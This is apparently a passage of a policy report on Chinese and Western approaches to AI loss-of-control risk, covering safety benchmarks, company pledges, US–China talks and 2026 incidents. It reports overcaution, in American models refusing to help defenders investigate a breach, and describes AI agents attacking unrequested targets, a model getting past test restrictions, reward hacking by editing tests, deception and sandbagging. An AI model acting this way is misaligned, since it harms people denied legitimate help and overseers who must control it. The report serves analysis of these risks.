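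The platform lists models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 85 and 80. B is left out because A is more capable and less safe. A is listed because the only more capable model, C, is safer. C is listed because no model is more capable, even though it has the best safeguards of the three. A listed model is therefore not necessarily badly protected. Most of the listed models are reasoning models, which score far higher than others for capability and about the same for safety.

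The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that risk had increased most in loss of control. The highest Risk Index in that area had risen by 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The highest index is the worst score any model has reached so far, so it can never fall, and a single bad model can raise it. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, which may account for much of the 50%. Risk stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models.

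One of the tests behind the loss-of-control figures is MASK, which measures honesty. Testers ask a model a plain question to learn what it treats as true, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a low score could also come from a model that complies too readily with users, for example by writing a false press release on request. A high score doesn't rule out loss of control either, since an honest model could still be hard to stop.

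By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, probably because misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of requests for bomb recipes and reward the model for refusing them. Developers have no comparable collection of everything a deceptive agent might do, and a model that learns to look honest to its graders may not be honest elsewhere. If models become more capable while safety against loss of control stays the same, the overall risk still rises.

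Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August, its *AI Safety in China* announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. That rise is far larger than the earlier increases of 17–50% over a whole year. Models improved quickly in 2026, but the new version may also use harder tests or combine the scores differently, so the old and new figures should not be joined into one curve.

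Unlike the companies' own evaluators, Concordia AI is independent of the companies it tests. But it helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework, belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, and publishes the newsletter through which many foreigners learn about both. The Chinese evidence on loss of control therefore comes from fewer independent sources than it seems to.

A benchmark from Zeng Yi's group supplies some of the evidence that his People's Daily interview lacked. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 with Zeng as last author, tested more than twenty leading models. The group reported widespread weaknesses, particularly in agents that act with risky autonomy and in catastrophic and existential risks. How widespread the weaknesses appear depends on where the testers set the pass mark, but the group reached much the same conclusion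 as Concordia AI using different tests.

### The state-backed tester

CAICT's tests have more official weight than any of these because CAICT works under the industry ministry. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024 with tests of harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in use. Version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, adds "frontier safety", which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also includes new tests for industries such as energy and finance, and for agents and the platforms they run on. Three months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control over AGI only "medium-low" priority, so it evidently thinks the risk is worth testing for even at that priority.

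CAICT may not carry out the whole plan. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT's published results narrowed in 2025 to two subjects, invented facts and the security of coding models, and that most of the coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test for all the frontier risks and publish the results.

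In the first results of 2026, agents on users' devices seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Regulation probably explains much of this difference. Since 2023, companies have had to check their models' output before launch, but nobody has required a comparable check of agents' actions. A compulsory test for loss of control might therefore raise scores quickly, though perhaps only on the behaviour it covers.

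CAICT's procedure also limits what outsiders can learn. According to ChinAI, companies register their models, CAICT tests them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. CAICT has also usually left names out of the results, so a hospital choosing an agent could not tell which ones had failed. CAICT's January 2026 governance report also says that safety testing is getting harder.

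No other official Chinese body clearly does this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association did not seem to be set up to test frontier models itself when the Carnegie Endowment studied it in June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, so the association is its counterpart mainly at conferences.

### What companies promise and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms signed safety commitments in which they promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be open about what the models can do. Thirteen companies signed further commitments on agents in early February 2026, shortly before OpenClaw drew wide attention to the subject.

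These promises do not say what test result would make a company hold a model back. Some foreign developers have published policies that do, at least in outline, by naming abilities that would pose a severe risk and require new protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, none of them Chinese. A Chinese company may have unpublished thresholds, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them, and its managers can change them when a rival is about to release a better model.

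The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies, and none scored above C- on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very capable systems under control. DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral each received an overall grade of F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey.

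The grades depend largely on what companies publish, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would still score badly. The institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks and may grade more harshly than others would. Even so, not publishing test results is itself a problem when a company releases open weights, because the people who download them need to know what the developer has checked.

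In *The problem with DeepSeek*, Transformer could not establish whether the company had done any safety testing on its V3.2 model. Transformer thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but pointed out that a developer has to find out whether a model is dangerous before releasing its weights. By October 2026, Concordia AI had covered DeepSeek's methods against "reward hacking" by agents, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by editing the test that checks its code. Preventing this is a small, practical part of the control problem, whether or not a developer calls it that.

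Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, seems to be more forthcoming. By the time the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the company had told the institute more about how it assesses risks than it had before. In August 2026 it made its GLM-5.3 model available but delayed releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk.

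The delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai announced a programme in which maintainers of open-source software can have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. A staged release is a sensible measure against criminals, who lose their advantage if victims repair their software first. It would help against loss of control only if Z.ai used the extra weeks to look for deception or resistance to shutdown, and the company gave cybersecurity as its reason for the delay. Still, the release shows that a Chinese company will delay releasing open weights because of a danger it has found, even in a very competitive market.

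None of the reported work of ByteDance's new AI data and safety department is a test for loss of control. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit, on a par with Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and with Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously ran platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and grading data for ByteDance's models. Cleaner data may make a model a little more honest, judging by the Shanghai laboratory's results.

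### The breaches of summer 2026

Two breaches drew responses in China, one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 and one by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August.

China had no part in causing the first breach, but a Chinese company's model was soon used to investigate it. Hugging Face told reporters that it had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on leading American models made them refuse to help. This was useful publicity for Z.ai, which was presenting its next model as a tool for defenders. It also shows that safeguards against misuse can hinder defenders, since a model that refuses every request that looks like hacking can't help the victim of an attack investigate it.

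The government responded in September and October with Wang Lihong's warning, the new cases in TC260's framework and the draft export controls. In late October, Concordia AI reported new limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, another measure against misuse.

The breaches also showed how quickly test results go out of date. Liu and colleagues had found in February that models solved easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and that they seldom recovered when a first attempt went wrong. Five months later, AI agents acting on their own carried out a break-in, which a reader of those results could fairly have thought was some way off. The agents were newer than any model in the Shanghai tests, and they came from a laboratory whose models had looked comparatively safe in Concordia AI's first report.

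The Kimi case raises a different problem, since a British government institute saw a Chinese model get past its restrictions. At the first meeting of TC260's working group in March, Zhou Bowen proposed that countries explore ways to recognise one another's test results, which would at least let a Chinese regulator act on a British finding. His own laboratory runs tests that might find such behaviour in China.

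## What does China propose to other countries?

Since 2023 China has asked other countries to keep AI under human control, but much of its AI diplomacy aims to give poorer countries a share of the technology and a say in its rules. The more specific proposals for dealing with AI that escapes human control come from scientists, some with official connections. In 2026 China restarted talks on AI with the United States. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and the United States says they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

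### The 2023 Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but gave no test of whether a developer has done so. In the passages MIRI quotes, the foreign ministry also encourages using AI to prevent AI risks and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. The preference for the UN matters because developing countries are a majority there, and many of them care more about getting access to AI than about losing control of it.

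Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, as did the United States. Most of the declaration is mild. The signatories agree that AI should be safe, trustworthy and "human-centric", and that countries can best deal with its international risks by cooperating. But they also say that substantial risks can come from deliberate misuse or from unintended problems of control, in which a system does not do what people meant it to do. China thus accepted something close to the narrow idea of loss of control ten months before TC260 published the first edition of its framework. Because the declaration was negotiated and not binding, it is better evidence of what China was willing to accept than of its actual worries.

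### The Action Plan of July 2025

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at WAIC in July 2025, is more practical. Its 13 proposals cover innovation and infrastructure as well as safety. According to Concordia AI, the safety proposals include emergency response, more research into how models reach their decisions, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and a global framework for sharing information about threats. China also wants countries to share platforms for safety tests and recognise the results.

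Mutual recognition of test results would give a Chinese regulator grounds to act on a foreign finding about loss of control, such as the British finding about Kimi K3. But countries would first have to agree on what a test should measure, and Chinese tests have focused on whether a model complies with Chinese law and values.

It is unclear who is supposed to carry out the plan. The foreign ministry put it on its website, but China issued it under the conference's name, and Concordia AI found no government body publicly assigned to implement it. At the same conference, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, told a meeting of ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international organisations that technological monopolies and the gap between countries with and without AI were major challenges. Safety was on the meeting's agenda, but the official account did not emphasise it.

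### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation at the 2025 conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Asia Society reports that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Cuba, but no major Western democracy. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

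Chinese official media had listed three goals for the planned organisation: cooperation on innovation, narrowing the gap between countries, and coordinated governance. None of these implies a power to inspect laboratories or stop a model's release. The first benefits offered also concerned development. Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

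WAICO still seemed to be at an early stage in late 2026. After the July conference, Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the relevant part of Asia Society's report, was waiting for WAICO's first substantive programme of work. In early November, the leaders of China's legislature put a treaty up for ratification, presumably WAICO's.

Graylin describes two views of how WAICO relates to the UN. The first is that China is building a rival that will set standards, and make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, before the UN agrees on anything binding. The second is that WAICO's training and computing programmes fit well with a fund that Guterres has proposed for the same purposes. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO would do, so he recommends that Western countries take part as observers. There is demand for what WAICO offers.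 The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva ten days before the signing, received more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-government groups put safety first, while governments gave priority to building their own capacity.

WAICO's membership limits what it could do about loss of control more than its agenda does. Few members besides China are likely to train models near the frontier, so WAICO could not supervise most of the laboratories where an advanced system might escape. It could do more about the passive form of loss of control, for example by training officials to check AI systems that their governments might otherwise trust.

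### An association instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions, was launched in Paris in February 2025 during the French AI Action Summit. It gave China a body to send to meetings between government institutes that study the safety of advanced AI, such as those set up by Britain and the United States. Its government backing was not publicly confirmed until July, when Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency said that several institutions had founded it "with the support of the government".

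A foreign government that reaches an understanding with the association gets assurances from some of China's best-connected experts, but not from a ministry that can make a company comply. A government institute such as Britain's, by contrast, has its own staff and answers to a minister, who can act on its findings.

The arrangement also has the advantage that academics can discuss extreme risks more freely than officials can. According to MIRI, the association's leaders include Andrew Yao, Zeng Yi and the public policy scholar Xue Lan, who have all voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", which no Chinese minister is known to have said so plainly.

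At WAIC in 2025, the association hosted the conference's first plenary on safety, where organisers released a new version of the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese firms had made the previous December. Five more firms had joined, and the signatories now promised to take part in international dialogue on AI safety. They also promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the text did not define this phrase and no longer mentioned agents or robots.

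### What the scientists ask governments to do

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading computer scientists and policy experts from China, the United States, Canada and elsewhere since 2023. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
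- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

Only the line on weapons is mainly about misuse. The others concern what a system does or could do by itself, so they are much closer to the narrow definition of loss of control than most official Chinese texts are. They are also hard to apply. Companies already use AI to write the code for the next model, with people nominally in charge, so the line on self-improvement depends on what counts as approval. If an engineer accepts a thousand changes a day, more than anyone could read in a week, that approval is fairly weak.

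The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, produced a statement called the Shanghai Consensus. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. They called for developers to give assurances that their most advanced systems are safe, for verifiable global red lines, and for investment in research on AI that is safe by design. Verification is the most demanding of these requests, because a government would have to let outsiders learn something about its companies' most valuable models.

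The scientists have access to officials who could act on their advice. Before the 2025 conference, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and Hinton later met a vice minister of science. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in these meetings, although the official accounts do not specify which risks they discussed.

The World Internet Conference report of November 2025, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, focuses more on institutions. According to AI Safety in China, its contributors complain that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border tests of frontier models, and they want a broader system with the UN at its centre. They ask governments to agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten humanity, and to restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and chemical, biological and nuclear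 weapons. Governments would also prepare emergency procedures and share testing tools for early warning.

This plan fits China's official position better than the red lines do. Wider participation would make the system more legitimate but could make the testing worse. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon reveals something about how to build one, so the people who run it will not want to share it with 190 governments. A workable system might let every country help set the rules and receive the warnings, while a much smaller group ran the dangerous tests.

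### The talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, a second round never reached the agenda.

China and the United States have each been reluctant to discuss AI safety at different times. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unreceptive at first. It became willing after seeing that the talks could do it little harm and that the world expected both powers to lead. The Trump administration then dismissed AI safety altogether, until Anthropic began briefing it on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026.

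Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue in more general terms, saying the two countries should work together on developing and governing AI.

The first round took place in the United States in September, alongside trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi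 agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The American name for the dialogue can mislead because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole. The dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the scientists' sense. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese official usage suggests otherwise. In Xinhua's account of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi speaks of 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). Only Trump speaks of 超级智能 (superintelligence), which he names along with farm products and energy as a promising area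 for cooperation.

In Shenzhen, Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the English wording of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but he also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers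 few results* (2026).

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a second round for 27 November and were still preparing its agenda and list of participants. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they left out the definitions, so their conversation does not replace a meeting of the people who would have to write them.

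### Human control of weapons

The most specific commitment between China and the United States is still Xi's agreement with Biden, in Lima in November 2024, that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no known way to verify it, and an outsider could hardly inspect a nuclear command system for AI. But both governments have their own reasons to keep it, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war.

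China takes a broader position in its arms control white paper of November 2025, asking countries to keep weapon systems under human control and to have ways of responding when something goes wrong. It also extends the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" to military applications.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to military AI in general, but he gave two different standards. In a CNBC interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first standard would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who has four seconds to approve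 a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but not necessarily in control of it.

China may not understand the agreement in the same way. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement may well exist, but the public evidence for it comes from one side.

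Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. He argued that otherwise commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. This is passive loss of control in a setting where it could kill people quickly. Liao also said that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. That goal gives it a reason to keep human involvement in decisions brief, and any army that expects to face a faster opponent has the same reason.

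### Can the talks deal with loss of control?

The more hopeful case starts with the stated aims of China and the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Neither government would gain from an AI system that escaped its developers' control, whereas one could gain at the other's expense on chips, Taiwan and most other subjects they discuss.

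The incident channel could be useful even if China and the United States never agree on what loss of control means. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at a company's laboratory in Hangzhou and attacks a hospital network in Ohio. American investigators trace the attack to China and reasonably suspect the Chinese state. Beijing could use the channel to identify the model, explain what the company was doing to stop it, and ask for help finding copies on American servers. That would reduce the danger Li Yan described, that the two powers would misjudge each other.

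However, Washington might not believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to send it. Both governments would need to agree on what evidence to share, such as laboratory logs, and get used to reporting small incidents honestly before a large one happens. Beijing can also report only what it knows, so the channel would depend partly on whether China carries out its plan to require developers to disclose incidents.

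Graylin heard a similar idea in a session on AGI cooperation in Shanghai. The speakers cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions while remaining rivals. For AI, China and the United States would need a shared list of incident types, a standard reporting form and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. Several people Graylin met also supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

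There is also a strong case that the two governments can negotiate only about misuse. Graylin himself expects proposals about loss of control to get little traction with Chinese regulators or laboratories. In May, Bessent emphasized keeping models from non-state actors, which gives both governments a common enemy. The Fudan analysis points out that this focus moves the talks away from their own military and intelligence rivalry, so neither has to restrain itself. They may be able to cooperate on biological weapons in particular. Xiao Xi of Jilin University wants the UN to coordinate work on biosafety, and in 2025 Trump supported using AI to verify the treaty that bans such weapons.

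Misuse may not be an easy subject either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to Gewirtz in May that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists getting hold of AI, because when Chinese leaders feel under siege, they are usually thinking of the American government. Gewirtz disagreed, saying he knew of no government more inclined to plan for the worst. He attributed China's relative lack of concern about AI and biological weapons to its assumptions about what AI adds to existing dangers, and thought those assumptions might be changing. If he is right, new evidence about what models can do could change China's view of misuse, and perhaps of loss of control too.

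There is less disagreement about a grand bargain. Sheehan has very low expectations of a deal in which each country holds back if the other does, or of a hotline that both would use immediately when something went wrong. He would put the effort into technical talks about testing. He argues that Chinese laboratories, busy complying with their government's rules, test much less for frontier risks than American ones do, so better Chinese tests would make Americans safer. Learning how to test for an ability can help a laboratory build it, but Sheehan thinks the two sides could share fairly general methods.

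The difficulty Sheehan describes is much smaller for some tests of loss of control. A method for catching a model that underperforms on purpose would do little to help anyone make a weapon, and each government has good reason to want the other's laboratories to use it. A test of whether a model can break out of its environment is more sensitive because it also measures hacking skill. The talks could therefore begin with tests for deception and sabotage of shutdown, rather than with misuse, which seems politically easier. They would take place in a poor atmosphere. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and the day after the meeting Bessent said that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

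## How do Chinese and Western views of loss of control differ?

Chinese and Western experts who worry about losing control of AI describe much the same danger, but they disagree about slowing down and about who should check the laboratories. Opinion is also divided within the United States and within China. In September 2026 President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, while Anthropic researchers were warning of human extinction. In China, CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks, while Zeng Yi has advised developers to go a little slower.

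### Three degrees of loss of control

Western writers have not agreed on a definition either. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and governments. Some definitions covered failures that already happen, while others required a highly advanced or superintelligent system. The *Playbook* therefore compares scenarios by how much harm they would do, how many people they would affect, and how hard they would be to stop. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control, and Chinese texts fall into all three.

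| Degree | Meaning | Chinese texts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, but below the economic threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event | The May 2026 policy on "operational loss of control" in agents; the OpenClaw warnings |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain | TC260's scenario of an agent that attacks a computer system by itself and causes a widespread incident |
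| Strict loss of control | Permanent, and humanity dies out | Gao Wen's 2023 warning of extinction; the World Internet Conference report's reference to human survival |

TC260's framework covers loss of control at every scale, from a warehouse robot that disrupts its fleet to risks to human survival. Channel NewsAsia reports that an expert commentary on CAC's website refers to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. Xi described no scenario in his July speech, so it is unclear what kind of loss of control he had in mind. Rebecca Arcesati suspects he meant only that AI systems go wrong in operation. That would still fall within the Western range of meanings, since Apollo Research counts ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment among the possible triggers of loss of control.

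Only extinction counts as the scale's top degree, so a world in which people survive but permanently lose the power to decide has no clear place on it. The narrow definition in the International AI Safety Report would include that world, and the essay on human judgement in the Party's theory journal is about a milder version of it. The scale also measures harm rather than behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face counts as a deviation because it did little economic damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats it as one of two main reasons to slow down.

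### Who holds which view

| Position | What loss of control means | Likelihood | Main cause | Who must act | Remedy | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials | Anything from an agent's error to AI that competes for control | Unlikely soon, in CAICT's ranking | Technical flaws, unsafe use, rivalry between states | The state, and companies under it | Standards, assessment, early warning, emergency response | At the edges of official texts |
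| Chinese scientists who warn | AI that people cannot direct or stop | Seldom a number | Wrong goals, self-improvement, competition | Developers and governments | Safer design, red lines | Some raise it openly |
| American laboratories | Agents that act far beyond what anyone asked | Serious within months or years | Self-improvement, commercial racing | Laboratories first, then governments | Pacing, outside evaluators | Some staff raise it openly |
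| White House | A robot takeover | A "hoax" | — | Mainly companies | A voluntary accord; staying ahead of China | Dismissed |
| European Union | A named risk of general-purpose models | — | — | Developers of those models | A code of practice under the AI Act | — |
| United Kingdom | Systems that do not do what people meant | — | Growing abilities | Developers and a government institute | Government tests | — |
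| Campaigners | Superintelligence beyond anyone's control | Too high to accept | Building it at all | Governments | A moratorium | Central |
| Sceptics | A story that helps to sell AI | Very low | Companies' interest in hype | — | Competition | Treated as marketing |

American lawmakers and officials disagree about loss of control. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal both refer to it, but Trump told an industry summit that "the AI will not be taking over the rest of the world", according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable but also wanted to stay ahead of China. Trump's administration still agreed to an AI incident channel with Beijing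 later that month.

Europe's method is closer to China's than the White House's is. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk for developers to consider, much as TC260's framework does. Britain relies more on tests by its AI Security Institute.

Western scientists are more willing than Chinese scientists to estimate the probability that advanced AI will end humanity. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% within thirty years, and ETV Bharat reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts it above 10% within a decade. These are personal guesses by people already worried enough to speak out, and CAICT has published no comparable estimate.

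Hubinger's estimate and CAICT's ranking could both be right. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which an official could reasonably call unlikely in the near term. The disagreement would then be about what a 1% yearly risk of extinction justifies. Under CAICT's method, low likelihood can outweigh extreme severity, whereas campaigners think the severity is reason enough to stop. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than any the laboratories have made.

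There is more agreement about causes. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that increasingly think they may need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone. Liu Yidong and Zheng Nanning have made much the same argument in China.

### What the slowdown proposals ask for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the software developer Simon Willison, it has 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, which they say the world currently lacks (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination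 to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. In terms of Ding Xuexiang's comparison of safety to a car's brakes, they want the brakes built before anyone needs them.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people could understand and control it. His second was that, at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

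He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently, and researchers would have learned little from them. Current models show these behaviors, so researchers can study them. In his view, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order and that companies would keep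 training models throughout.

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

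### How China replied

Chinese state media responded within two days. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The next day, China Daily called the essay and the support it received from OpenAI's Sam Altman and from Elon Musk a "coordinated play". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the editorial said the aims were to blunt China's advance, win a favourable policy environment at home and keep investors enthusiastic. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the editorial added.

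Neither newspaper denied that AI could escape control. Global Times argued that excluding China would raise "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily wanted the two countries to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and saw the planned talks on AI safety as an opportunity.

The foreign ministry's response changed from one day to the next. On Monday, 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about the essay and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. On Tuesday, he was asked about the American warnings in general and was much milder. He said AI's incredible speed made it all the more important to calibrate regulation and promptly strengthen safeguards, which is close to Xi's sentence about loss of control. He added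 that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat. The ministry seems to have objected more to what Amodei wanted to do about China than to his account of the danger.

TC260 published the third edition of its framework on the same Monday. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that the new edition refers to recursive self-improvement, the dynamic Amodei had cited two days earlier. The same concern therefore appeared in an official Chinese document and in an American essay that Chinese state media were attacking.

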